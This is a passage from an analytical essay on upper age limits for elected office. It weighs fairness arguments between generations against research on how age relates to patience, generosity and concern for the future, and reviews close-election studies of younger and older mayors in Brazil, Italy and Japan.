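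Introducing an age limit treats generations unequally. Suppose a limit of 75 takes effect in 2026, when Ruth is 75 and Omar is 35. Ruth has already had 45 years of eligibility, and Omar will have had the same by 2066. But Ruth spent her career in a system where members could stay into their eighties, so she had to wait for them to leave or die, while Omar will have forty years in which the limit keeps opening seats. The rule excludes Ruth and gives her almost none of its benefit, while a colleague ten years older than she is has had 55 years of eligibility and loses nothing important.

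Policy Options allows for this by requiring that such a rule be "grandfathered in correctly", which means exempting people who had arranged their lives under the old one. The exemption makes the rule fairer but delays its effect. If the law exempted everyone who is already 50, it wouldn't remove anyone until the early 2050s, and the officials whose age prompted it would all keep their seats.

An age limit also takes more from people who enter politics late, even when it has been in force all their lives. The table assumes that each person could otherwise have served until 85.

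| Age on entering politics | Years available with no limit | Years available with a limit of 75 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 45 | 18% |
| 50 | 35 | 25 | 29% |
| 65 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

People who enter politics at 65 may have spent earlier decades raising children, running a business or practising medicine. Some could not have started sooner. The Constitution requires senators to have been citizens for nine years, so an immigrant who becomes a citizen at 60 cannot serve until 69, which leaves time for one six-year term before 75. The whole-lives argument shows that the rule gives everyone the same years of eligibility, but not everyone is equally able to use them.

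Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people experience ageing differently. Older women face more stigma than older men, and some people's bodies wear out sooner. He accepts, though, that the argument may work for rules based on date of birth, such as a fixed age limit.

### Equals at the same moment

Equality over whole lives isn't enough to make an arrangement just. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure asks readers to picture a city where the young live in lovely homes and the old in miserable, overcrowded ones. Everybody gets a turn at both, so no life as a whole is worse than another, yet the city still seems wrong. She argues that this is because people should be able to stand as equals at every age. Inequality between young and old is unjust when it amounts to or enables domination, segregation or marginalisation, even if the victims were once better off or will be later.

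Some goods can't be shared by taking turns. In *Justice Across Ages*, a reply to critics of her 2021 book of the same name, Bidadanure (2023) considers a society where people have free speech for only part of their lives. She rejects it because people can't relate to others as equals while they lack a basic liberty. A flatmate who does all the cleaning this year in return for something else is still an equal, but living under the other flatmate's arbitrary rule would make them an inferior, even if the two swapped places every year.

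An upper age limit for office falls somewhere between the chores and free speech. A barred 80-year-old can still vote, speak, campaign, give money and run a party, and people in their sixties and seventies, who share many of the same interests, may still hold a large share of the seats, so it's hard to call the limit domination. But standing for election is one way citizens show that nobody is above them, and a law declaring everyone over a certain age unfit for it could well feel like a demotion. I suspect this is why the reason given for a limit matters so much.

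An age limit is less insulting if lawmakers defend it as a way of taking turns, like a term limit, than if they defend it by calling the old selfish.

Several of Moyn's critics think he comes close to the insulting version. The New Republic finds his picture of an ageing society extremely dark, and Current Affairs' *Old People Aren't The Problem* replies that many old people are lonely, mocked and targeted by scammers. Malik (2024), in *The Rule of the Old*, blames class more than age, because wealth and power accumulate within certain families and put their oldest members in strong positions. These criticisms apply more to a general indictment of the old than to an age limit for Congress. A limit of 80 would affect about two dozen sitting members, and letting them keep their seats would not help lonely old people outside Congress.

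### Seats for the young

Young people, who hold few seats in most parliaments, can also complain about their standing. In the United States, people aged 65 and over make up about 23% of the electorate, according to Poama and Volacu, while people over 65 make up half of Congress, according to the Prindle Institute essay.

A legislator doesn't have to be young to serve the young. Van Parijs similarly argues that an energetic childless politician who wants parents' votes may defend their interests better than an exhausted parent would. But young members may be valuable even if they vote exactly as older members do. A 25-year-old who sees very few people of their generation in the legislature may conclude that governing is for other people. Van Parijs suggests that this may be partly why the young vote less. In the 2018 midterm elections, 35% of Americans aged 18 to 29 voted, compared with 66%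 of those aged 65 and over. His suggestion is a conjecture, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as young people having less free time and moving house more often.

Supporters of age limits who apply the whole-lives argument to the old must also apply it to the young. If an 80-year-old has no complaint because she was eligible for decades, a 25-year-old has none either, because he can expect his generation to hold most of the seats when he is 55. Anyone who thinks the present shortage of young members is unfair must care about equality between people of different ages now, and by that standard the old may object to being excluded.

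Bidadanure's theory suggests taking both complaints seriously by asking whether either group is being pushed to the margins. People over 65 could lose their oldest representatives and still have far more seats than their numbers would give them, whereas people under 30 already have hardly any. This argument supports a limit of 80 much better than a limit of 65, which would exclude nearly a quarter of the electorate from office. But a limit of 80 would do little for the 25-year-old, since middle-aged newcomers would take most of the vacated seats.

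## Experiments and surveys on age and concern for the future

The case for replacing old officials rests on the assumption that people with little time left care less about later consequences. A well-known psychological account, socioemotional selectivity theory, partly supports this. It holds that people who sense that their time is running short turn from future goals to present ones, and from themselves to others. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aging and Economic Preferences* that researchers usually take the theory to predict that older people will be less patient but more generous. In an official deciding on a thirty-year policy, those tendencies would work against each other.

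### Money now or more money later

Researchers usually test patience by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In an example the University of Basel gives from a German study, the choice is between 200 euros today and about 310 euros in a year. Someone who takes the 200 euros turns down a 55% return. Researchers vary the later sum to find the amount at which a person becomes willing to wait, then use that amount to calculate a discount rate.

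Early studies found opposite relationships between age and discounting, the tendency to value money less the later it arrives. In the first study Bagaïni and colleagues collected, published in 1994, older people discounted much less than younger people, with a correlation of −0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. The second, published in 2002, found the reverse, with a correlation of 0.30. When Bagaïni and colleagues combined 50 articles covering 115,496 people, the correlation was −0.04. Older people were very slightly more patient, so that of two adults picked at random, the older would be the more patient about 51 times in 100.

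*Temporal Discounting Across Adulthood*, an earlier review by Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues (2020), combined 37 studies of 104,737 people and got −0.068, with a margin of error that included zero. Bagaïni and colleagues built on its list of studies, so the two results are not independent.

Patience can rise and then fall with age even when the overall correlation between the two is near zero. *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023), which drew on 105 articles and included children, found that patience rises until about 50 and then declines. In *Age Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, Richter and Mata (2018) found a similar but weak pattern when 1,491 people from a representative sample of German households chose between real payments. Middle-aged people were the most patient when the delay was twelve months, but not when it was one month. Seaman and colleagues, however,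 found little sign of a curve in twelve sets of individual data. If the curve is real, it slightly strengthens the case for an age limit, because newly elected members of Congress are in their fifties on average.

Nearly all of these studies compare people of different ages at one moment, so they mix age effects with cohort effects. Kureishi, Paule-Paludkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Time Preferences over the Life Cycle and Household Saving Puzzles*, used a Japanese survey of the same people every year from 2010 to 2018. Each year, respondents said how much they would want in thirteen months instead of 10,000 yen (about 90 dollars) in one month. The average discount rate was 14.1% a year, equivalent to asking for about 11,500 yen.

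Across the whole sample, the discount rate fell by only 0.03 percentage points for each extra year of age. When Kureishi and colleagues followed individuals and allowed for changes in interest rates, it fell by 0.19 points a year, or about 6.5 points between the ages of 40 and 75. Both figures can be right if earlier generations were less patient at any given age. Japanese people in their seventies would then have become more patient as they aged, but started out less patient than their grandchildren's generation.

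The result depends on interest rates accounting for whatever else changed in Japan during those years. If the whole country was becoming more patient for some other reason, part of that trend would look like an effect of ageing. Kureishi and colleagues got similar results when they used inflation, economic growth or stock market returns instead, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

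Income also affects patience. *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2024) compared Americans aged 35 to 50 with those aged 65 to 80 and found no age difference in patience among people with household incomes above $80,000. US senators earn more than twice that, so this comparison is probably more relevant to them than one between people with average incomes.

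### Why a year says little about thirty

A 75-year-old American has roughly a 3% chance of dying within a year, so a one-year delay hardly tests whether people neglect what they won't live to see. Suppose two people value later money as much as money today, except that it is worthless to them if they die before receiving it. The table uses the US survival rates given earlier to show how large a later payment each would need to give up 200 euros today.

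| Delay | Chance of being alive, from age 40 | Amount needed at 40 | Chance of being alive, from age 75 | Amount needed at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | over 99% | about 200 euros | about 97% | 206 euros |
| 10 years | 97% | 206 euros | 62% | 323 euros |
| 20 years | 92% | 217 euros | 14% | about 1,430 euros |
| 30 years | 81% | 247 euros | under 1% | over 20,000 euros |

The risk of death justifies a 75-year-old asking for about 6 euros more than a 40-year-old to wait a year for a payment. That difference would be hard to detect in an experiment where many people turn down an extra 110 euros. Over a thirty-year wait, the risk of death would outweigh all other factors, but no experiments run that long.

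A discount rate measured over one year also cannot simply be applied to thirty. In the worked example of a policy that costs 10 now and yields 20 in thirty years, even an official certain to live that long would accept only with a discount rate below about 2.3%. At the Japanese average of 14.1%, the 20 would be worth about 0.3. If the surveyed rates held over thirty years, almost everyone, young or old, would reject nearly every long-term investment.

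The likely explanation is that people don't discount at a steady rate. *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting* (Lu and Loeckenhoff, 2024) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted people's choices best. On this curve, a reward that arrives in *t* years keeps 1 ÷ (1 + *kt*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience, so its value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A *k* of 0.15 gives nearly the same answer at one year as the Japanese average, but at thirty years it makes the 20 worth about 3.6, compared with 0.3 at a steady rate. The same answer to a one-year question can therefore fit two curves that differ twelvefold at thirty years, the period that matters for climate or debt.

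Lu and Loeckenhoff also asked 461 Americans aged 18 to 96 about longer delays, of up to ten years. Ten years is long enough for the risk of death to matter, since more than a third of 75-year-olds die within that time. Yet the older participants discounted later rewards less than the younger ones did. This is some of the best evidence that old people don't disregard the years they may not live to see, although the sample is small and a payment that arrives after someone's death can still go to their children.

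Studies of delayed losses are closer to decisions about public debt, where the choice is often between paying now and paying more later. *Age, Income, and the Discounting of Delayed Monetary Losses* reports that older adults gave more weight to later payments than younger adults did, and so chose options that limited their long-run losses. The age difference grew with the size of the loss. But the participants would have to make these payments themselves, while a senator who votes to borrow mostly commits other people to pay. Experiments on private debts cannot show how much that difference matters to an 80-year-old.

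There is very little evidence on delays longer than ten years. In a summary of their own work on age and delay, researchers at UT Dallas (2022) listed such delays among the questions for future studies.

Two smaller studies suggest that a short remaining life may still affect patience in ways that do not show up in the averages. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, tested 120 people aged 22 to 96 and found that older people put more weight on the present when choosing how to spend their time, but not when choosing between sums of money. *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality* followed 406 people, mostly in their eighties, for up to five years. Their patience was unrelated to their age, but the 62 who died had been less patient at the start than those who survived. They had also been older,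 in worse health and less mentally sharp, and people with lower mental scores tended to be less patient. It is therefore hard to say whether nearness to death or declining health and ability made them impatient.

### Giving money away

Whether older people are more generous matters to the argument, as does their patience about their own money. In the worked example, a 75-year-old's decision depended on how much they cared about people who would live after them.

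Older adults do seem to be more generous than younger adults, at least with money. *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 studies that compared adults averaging over 60 with adults averaging under 35. The older group behaved more generously by 0.31 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen older person would be more generous than a randomly chosen younger person about 59% of the time. The gap was larger for sharing money, at 0.53 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference for helping with tasks and comforting people.

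Many of these studies use the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. *Aging and wisdom* describes an analysis of 129 such experiments in which more than a third of all players gave nothing, but elderly players almost always gave at least half. But very few of the players were old, and two later studies found no relationship between age and giving.

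Wealth may explain much of the difference in generosity between older and younger adults. Li and colleagues found the difference only where the older participants had higher socioeconomic status than the younger ones. Ten dollars is worth less to a retired homeowner than to a student with rent to pay. When Bagaïni and colleagues looked only at choices about money, the correlation between age and generosity was 0.11 among 2,997 people. There were also signs that journals had published positive results more readily than null ones.

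In these experiments, the money nearly always goes to people who are alive now. Someone who gives half their winnings to a stranger today might still care little about people living in 2080.

### Reminders of death and the wish to leave something behind

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who studies management at Duke University, and her colleagues tested whether thinking about death makes people care more about those who will come later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes one experiment in which participants entered a $1,000 lottery and could promise part of any winnings to a charity for the poor. Participants first read either about an airline passenger killed in a freak accident or a neutral story. They then heard either that the charity would help people now or that it would help people in the future. Those who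 had read about the death promised more to the charity when it would help people in the future than when it would help people now.

In a second experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy. They decided how much the company should use immediately and how much should go to others, who would make better use of it. Participants who had been reminded of death gave more to future users. According to *It's only a matter of time*, the paper that reports both experiments, people normally give less to others in the future than to others in the present, and thoughts of death reversed this.

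If that is right, knowing that death is near could make an official care more about the distant future, the opposite of what the stake argument predicts. Wade-Benzoni explains the effect by the legacy motive, the wish to be remembered well or to leave something good to later generations.

Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effects of death reminders. Most of this research comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture and its values. In a classic experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised their country to one who criticised it. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. The effect was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

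Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report further failures to replicate the effects of death reminders. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* is more relevant to generosity, because its two experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, measured concern for other people as well as patriotism. There is also evidence that the published effects are inflated. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined 64 results on whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34, but after corrections for selective publication the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

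None of these studies repeated Wade-Benzoni's lottery or energy experiments, so they don't directly refute those findings. The *Registered Replication Report*, with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories, confirmed that reminders of death make people think about it. It remains doubtful whether those thoughts change what people do.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, came closest to testing the idea again. They asked 299 Americans to write about their own death, a visit to the dentist or a trip to the grocery shop, and then to say whether the needs of the present generation or those of future generations should come first. Of those who wrote about death, 63.2% put future generations first, compared with 51.5% of those who wrote about the dentist and 45.7% of those who wrote about shopping. The difference between death and shopping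 was statistically significant, but the difference between death and the dentist was not, so some of the effect could come from unpleasant thoughts in general. Writing about death also made people rate the United Nations' goals for sustainable development as less important, which would be unexpected if it had made them care more about the future.

Some evidence for the legacy motive doesn't depend on prompting people to think about death. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, recruited 312 Americans online and asked about half of them to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. All participants could then give part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average and the others gave $2.31, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations.

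The comparison group wrote nothing, so the extra dollar could reflect several minutes of thinking about doing good as much as a wish to be remembered. Participants who had just written about future generations may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Zaval and colleagues mention follow-up experiments in which thinking about their legacy seemed to change people's behaviour only where they felt some personal control over the outcome. The motive could therefore be stronger in office, since the chair of a Senate committee has far more control over energy policy than someone with a $10 bonus has over the climate.

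Concern for the future may also depend on how a decision is described. *Leaving a legacy*, by Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, reports six experiments in which people worried more about their legacy, and felt more guilt and responsibility, when they were passing on burdens than when passing on benefits. A senator might therefore feel worse about leaving a large debt than about failing to fund research that would have helped the same people.

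### Climate beliefs in New Zealand

Surveys can cover far more people than experiments, and some ask about real public problems. *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase* (Milfont, Zubielevitch and colleagues, 2021) used annual surveys of about 56,500 New Zealanders born between 1936 and 1995. The surveys followed individuals from 2009 to 2018, so the study could also compare generations as they aged. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statements "Climate change is real" and "Climate change is caused by humans".

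Older generations agreed less at the start, but over the following decade agreement rose at about the same rate in nearly every generation. If people lost belief in climate change as they aged, one would expect agreement in the older groups to fall, or at least to rise more slowly than in the younger ones. It did neither, and a model that treated the gap purely as an effect of age fitted the data much worse than one that let generations start from different levels.

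This looks like a cohort effect. However, climate news was reaching everyone during those years and could have hidden a small, steady loss of belief with age, if that loss was similar in every group. A gap between generations is still the simpler explanation, and the older generations were already changing their minds.

The age gap also does not appear everywhere. Milfont and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which younger adults were reliably more likely than over-50s to call climate change a major threat in only four of 23 countries, including the United States. They also cite an analysis of 87,988 people in which most environmental attitudes and behaviours had little or no relationship with age. Older people were, if anything, somewhat more likely to save natural resources.

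People can believe that humans are warming the planet without agreeing to pay for a solution. Neither statement in the New Zealand survey mentions a carbon tax, and a retired person who agrees with both may still vote against such a tax if it raises the heating bill. Climate beliefs also don't show what people think about school budgets or public debt, where the old and the young have more obviously different interests. A 75-year-old gains little personally from better primary schools and may lose a good deal if the government cuts pensions to reduce its borrowing.

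### From volunteers to officials

Almost 90% of the patience studies that Bagaïni and colleagues collected used imaginary money, and the real sums were usually small. Kureishi and colleagues argue that imaginary choices are still informative, because people in their survey with higher discount rates also saved less and smoked more. But saving and smoking are private habits. An official deciding on a reactor or a pension promise is spending public money, under pressure from colleagues, donors and voters, and will answer for the result in public. How patient someone is with 10,000 yen may have very little to do with how they would make such a decision.

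Older senators also differ from the average 80-year-old in a survey. Many spent decades working their way up through local and state politics, which few impatient people would do. Voters and parties then choose among them, and those still in office at 80 wanted to stay and were well enough to do so. Someone who runs for the Senate again at 79 may be more devoted to a cause than most people that age, or just less willing to give up power.

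## Close elections between younger and older mayors

Mayors control public budgets and answer to voters, so their records avoid the main weakness of experiments with volunteers. But simply comparing young mayors with old ones can mislead. Anastácio, Cruz and colleagues report in *Impactos de prefeitos eleitos na governança ambiental* that municipalities in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais with mayors aged 66 or over cleared, on average, about a quarter less native vegetation for their size than those with mayors aged 35 or under. Older mayors may protect vegetation more, or they may tend to win in places that have less left to clear.

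### How a near tie becomes an estimate

Suppose a 32-year-old beats a 58-year-old by 50.4% to 49.6% in one town, and a 58-year-old beats a 32-year-old by the same margin in another. Bad weather on election day could have reversed either result, so the two towns probably have similar voters, incomes and forests. If many such towns later diverge, the likely reason is who won.

A close-election design, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity, applies this idea to hundreds of races. Researchers collect races in which only one of the top two candidates is young. They calculate the young candidate's margin in each, which is +0.8 points in the first town and −0.8 in the second, and discard the lopsided races. Then they plot an outcome, such as the rate of forest clearing after the election, against that margin. They fit one line to the towns where the young candidate lost and another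 to those where the young candidate won. The gap between the lines at a margin of zero is the estimated effect of electing the young candidate.

Researchers usually check three things before trusting the gap. Young candidates shouldn't win a suspiciously large share of the closest races, because that could be a sign of cheating. Towns where the younger candidate narrowly won should have looked like towns where the younger candidate narrowly lost before the election. And electing a younger mayor should appear to have no effect on anything that happened before the mayor took office.

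Even when the design passes these checks and the outcome of a close election is nearly random, younger and older winners can differ in more than age. Among the Amazon mayors that Dahis and colleagues studied, 43% of the young winners had been to college, compared with 27% of the older winners, and 57% were married, compared with 71%. The young winners also belonged to a later generation. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, but not for unmeasured ones such as charm or energy.

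A close race can itself create differences between younger and older candidates besides age. Rinderle (2023), in *Youth representation in Brazilian municipalities*, explains this problem using work by the political scientist John Marshall. If voters distrust youth, a 28-year-old who wins about as many votes as a 50-year-old must have some other advantage, perhaps better schooling or a famous surname. Comparing close elections therefore estimates the combined effect of a mayor's youth and the other traits that tend to accompany it. The estimate also applies only to towns where the race between the two candidates was close.

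### Forest clearing in the Amazon

Dahis and colleagues used this design to compare forest clearing under young and older mayors in the Brazilian Amazon, with data from the 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections. They counted candidates as young if they were in the youngest fifth of that year's candidates, up to about age 35. They measured each municipality's yearly forest loss from satellite images, so local officials couldn't hide it. In the main comparison, young candidates won 79 mayoral terms and lost 90, all by less than ten percentage points. They were on average 17.8 years younger than their opponents.

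Electing the young candidate reduced yearly forest clearing, measured as a share of the forest that stood in 2000, by 0.56 percentage points. This is a 74% fall from the comparison group's average of 0.76%. In a municipality with 4,500 square kilometres of forest, about the Amazon average, it would save roughly 25 square kilometres a year.

The local economy didn't noticeably suffer under young mayors. Income per head was slightly higher, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Agriculture's share of the economy fell by 6.8 points and industry's rose by 3.9. Young mayors also spent about 3 points more of their budgets on education, where the average was 19.5%, and had lower liabilities, mostly because they took on less long-term debt. These results seem consistent with concern for the next thirty years.

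It's less clear how the young mayors reduced deforestation. Federal agencies do most of the enforcement against illegal clearing, though mayors can encourage or discourage it through farm support, roads and how much of it they tolerate. Young mayors did not devote a larger share of their budgets to the environment than other mayors did.

### How well the result holds up

The table gives the main estimate and others that Dahis and colleagues report, all adjusted for the mayor's characteristics. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance.

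| Comparison | Change in yearly clearing, in points | Standard error | Yearly observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest fifth against everyone older | −0.56 | 0.19 | 637 |
| The same, with equal weight on every race | −0.37 | 0.23 | 637 |
| The same, for clearing four years earlier | −0.37 | 0.51 | 598 |
| Youngest fifth against the oldest fifth (about 55 and over) | −0.34 | 0.32 | 169 |
| Aged 29 or under against everyone older | −0.02 | 0.49 | 166 |
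| Oldest fifth against everyone younger | +0.10 | 0.15 | 1,637 |
| The younger of any two candidates against the older | +0.03 | 0.09 | 3,766 |

The main estimate gives more weight to the closest races. If every race within the same margin is weighted equally, the effect shrinks by a third and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.108, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time). Other choices, such as fitting curves instead of straight lines, make the effect larger. This variation suggests that a few very close races have a lot of influence on the estimate. Without any line-fitting, the average rate of clearing was actually a little higher where the young candidate won (0.85%) than where the young candidate lost (0.74%).

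The check on clearing four years earlier is only limited evidence that the towns were alike beforehand. Dahis and colleagues point out that the estimate is not significant, but its standard error is so large that the check would probably not detect a real difference. The estimate, −0.37, is also about two-thirds the size of the main result, so some municipalities that chose young mayors may already have been clearing less.

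Another problem is that the 637 observations come from only 169 mayoral terms, and most are repeated measurements under the same mayor. A mayor who protects the forest in one year will probably do so in the next, so treating each year as separate evidence is likely to make the result look more certain than it is.

Some of the other estimates are too large to take literally. Under young mayors, greenhouse gas emissions for each real of local income fell by 11.7 kilograms, more than twice the comparison group's average of 5.1. A sample this small can show the direction of an effect but greatly exaggerate its size. Nishijima and Pal (2026), in *Green Mandates and the Politics in the Jungle*, applied the same design to left-wing mayors in 760 Amazon municipalities and found only uneven effects on deforestation. A mayor's age probably doesn't affect the forest far more than the mayor's politics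 does.

### Generation or years left to live

If young mayors do protect the forest, it could be because they will live to see what happens to it. Dahis and colleagues tested this by looking at every close race in which the top two candidates differed in age, not just those with a candidate under about 35. A ten-year age gap gives the younger candidate roughly ten more years to live, whether the two are 30 and 40 or 50 and 60. If years left were the reason, electing the younger candidate should have reduced clearing in all these races. It made no difference overall (+0.03) and had no detectable effect even when the candidates were more than thirty years apart.

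The original races also suggest that a longer remaining life does not explain the effect. A young mayor's estimated effect was −0.67 points when the opponent was less than ten years older and −0.41 when the opponent was more than thirty years older. If remaining life were responsible, the effect should have grown with the age gap.

Dahis and colleagues conclude that young mayors matter because they belong to a new generation that learned more about climate change at school. In a Spanish-language summary, Universidad del Rosario (2023) gives the same explanation. As further evidence, Dahis and colleagues note that senior mayors with a college degree presided over less clearing than those without one, while a degree made no significant difference among young mayors. They suggest that high schools now teach what people once learned only at college.

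The test is evidence against years left as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the generation is responsible. Something about being under 35 could matter in every generation, such as having small children or starting a career. The effect of young mayors was also significantly larger for women, although Dahis and colleagues say it did not vary with characteristics other than age. Only about one in eight of the young candidates was a woman, so the difference may be due to chance, but schooling alone would not explain it.

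A better test would follow people by year of birth. Someone born in 1975 counted as young at the 2004 election, at 29, but as older in 2016, at 41. If school lessons explain the result, mayors born in 1975 should still have been protecting the forest in their forties, but if being young explains it, they should have stopped. Dahis and colleagues do not report this comparison, and twelve years of elections may be too few for a clear answer.

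Dahis and colleagues also seem undecided about the explanation. The paper's opening summary attributes the effect to the new generation, while its conclusion says that young mayors' longer time horizons affect their decisions. A revised version from October 2023 keeps the generational explanation and adds that young mayors hire more young officials. Anastácio and colleagues cite a 2024 version in which the main effect is slightly smaller, at 0.49 points. The research was still a working paper at the end of 2025.

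If the generational explanation is right, the Amazon result supports replacing today's older officials sooner, perhaps through a temporary rule. It gives little support to a permanent limit, which would eventually remove the better-educated generation too.

### The rest of Brazil

The results from the Amazon have not shown up clearly elsewhere in Brazil. For a master's thesis, Rinderle examined 1,381 elections across the country in which a candidate of 29 or under faced someone at least five years older. She looked at how the winners divided their budgets and repeated the analysis for 45 combinations of age cutoff and age gap. Young mayors had no consistent effect on most kinds of spending. Education spending did not increase, and a few estimates pointed to a decrease, which casts doubt on the three-point rise in the Amazon.

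Her results are less informative about the environment. Most municipalities spend under 1% of their budgets on it, and she warns that her main comparison could have missed even a large effect. Her results also don't contradict the Amazon finding, since young mayors there didn't spend more on the environment either.

Anastácio and colleagues studied Minas Gerais, a large state outside the Amazon, and found that electing a mayor of 35 or under had no effect on environmental budgets, the clearing of native vegetation or fires. They suggest that Amazon mayors may take office under more pressure to protect the forest because it draws worldwide attention. Taken at face value, their margin of error rules out a fall in clearing anywhere near 74%.

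But the study's estimates are suspiciously near zero. Three of the nine main estimates are exactly zero, and the others are all within a tenth of their standard errors of zero. Even if mayors' ages made no difference, chance would normally scatter the estimates much more widely. Entering each race twice, once from each candidate's side, would produce this pattern, although other mistakes might too. A table meant to show results for the previous term also repeats another table's figures exactly. Until someone reruns the analysis, the study is weak evidence that young mayors make no difference.

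### Italian mayors before an election

In Italy, younger mayors behaved in a less far-sighted way. Alesina and colleagues studied municipal elections and budgets from 1998 onwards, looking for political budget cycles, in which governments raise spending just before an election to win votes. They focused on first-term mayors, because second-term mayors could not run again.

Alesina and colleagues used a different method from the one used in Brazil. A 2015 version of their paper used a regression discontinuity among other methods, but by 2019 they had decided that it wasn't fully appropriate, because younger winners of close races had more schooling and less experience in elected office than older ones, and were less likely to have been born locally. The published version mainly compares the same town under mayors of different ages, which accounts for lasting differences between towns but not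 for the other differences between younger and older mayors. It then repeats the analysis using only terms that followed a race decided by five points or less.

After close races, younger mayors raised capital spending, on things like roads and buildings, by 9 to 10 euros per head in the year before the next election. That is about an eighth of the average municipality's annual capital spending. Older mayors barely changed theirs. Over a full term, younger and older mayors spent about the same, so the younger mayors were timing their spending rather than investing more.

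Younger mayors were also more likely to be re-elected. Among those allowed to run again, 39% of mayors who had beaten an older rival won another term, compared with 30% of those who had beaten a younger one. Alesina and colleagues found no sign that younger mayors won more often because they governed better, either in house prices, which should rise in a well-run town, or in how quickly the municipality delivered the services it had budgeted for. They conclude that younger mayors respond more to elections because they have more of a career ahead of them. The extra spending had no clear link with re-election.

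The harm is probably modest, since a road built a year early to impress voters may still last for decades. The difference between younger and older mayors was also smaller where municipalities had to balance their budgets or where mayors earned more, so the temptation depends partly on rules that a government can change without removing anyone from office.

The Italian and Brazilian results are compatible, since a 35-year-old mayor could protect the forest throughout a term and still time the opening of a new road to suit the election. The Italian evidence shows that having decades left doesn't stop politicians from thinking about the next election, and may even encourage it.

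### Nurseries in Japan

The best evidence that younger mayors invest more in the future comes from Japan. For *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter for Social Spending?* (2023), McClean collected data on 12,191 candidates in mayoral elections between 2006 and 2019. Japanese mayors suit the study because they draft the municipal budget and nearly all run as independents, so party orders matter less than they would in a parliament. The median mayor was 62 when elected. McClean compared the change in spending from the year before the election to the year after in places that narrowly elected someone under 50 and places that narrowly elected someone 50 or older.

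Under the younger mayors, spending on child welfare rose by about 36% relative to places with older mayors, or nearly 21,000 yen (about $190) more per child. The margin of error runs from 6% to 74%. Spending on welfare for the elderly did not change significantly. When McClean looked at all elections, not just close ones, mayors under 50 were associated with an increase of only about 7%. That method controls less well for differences between towns, but the smaller estimate suggests that 36% may be too high for a typical municipality.

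Younger mayors also doubled investment in facilities such as nurseries, which can take several years to build, and cut short-term subsidies for families by about 23%. The stake argument predicts this, since a mayor thinking only about the next election would probably prefer to hand out money at once. The mayors McClean interviewed gave similar explanations. Younger ones spoke of policies "sustainable for the next 20 to 30 years", while older ones said age had given them "a clearer sense of what is achievable within a mayor's term".

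But many of the younger mayors also had a more immediate interest in nurseries. Those raising children increased child welfare spending by about 55%, and those without children by about 22%. One told McClean about struggling to find a nursery place for their own child. Like the American legislators with draft-age sons, these mayors had a family stake in the decision, and this time it led them to do something that many other families wanted. A parent can want a new nursery without caring about the distant future, so McClean's comparison of long-term and short-term spending can't fully separate concern for the future from the needs of young parents.

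An older mayor who spoke to McClean couldn't understand why young people complained about child care, since benefits were already much more generous than they had been for parents of the mayor's own generation. That sounds more like a cohort effect, because the mayor was judging today's families, in which both parents often work, by the standards of an earlier time. Today's young mayors may well make the same mistake about their grandchildren's generation.

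Younger mayors paid for some of the new buildings by issuing bonds, so later taxpayers will share the cost. This is reasonable for a nursery that will last for decades. However, the studies disagree about debt, since younger mayors borrowed less in the Amazon and more in Japan.

Evidence from other places on child care is mixed. *Young versus Old Politicians in Local Politics* (Hessami and Schirner, 2024) used close races between candidates of the same party for council seats in Bavaria and found that councils with more young members spent more on social programmes, mainly child care. In a master's thesis inspired by McClean's work, Benitez Alahija studied municipal terms between 2007 and 2015 and found no evidence that mayors younger than the median voter favoured spending on preschools or long-term care more than older mayors did.

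### Fifty-five against eighty

An upper age limit for Congress would mostly replace people in their eighties with people in their fifties, and hardly any of this research compares those age groups. Rinderle's main analysis counted mayors as young if they were 29 or under, and the Amazon study counted them as young if they were under about 35. In Italy, the average younger winner was 43 and the average older winner was 55. By the Amazon study's standards, most new members of the US House would be closer in age to the senior group than to the young one.

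The changes between 35 and 55 also differ from those between 55 and 80. By 55, most people have finished raising small children and are well into their careers. Between 55 and 80, the biggest changes are in health and in how many years someone has left. A study of young mayors can therefore find large effects that have nothing to do with having few years left, or miss effects that appear only near the end of life.

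In Italy, mayors' tendency to spend more before elections was fairly steady between the ages of 36 and 60 and seemed to weaken after that, though the estimates for separate age groups are rough. If the pattern is real, mayors over 60 manipulate their budgets less than mayors in their fifties, which is a small point in favour of keeping them in office.

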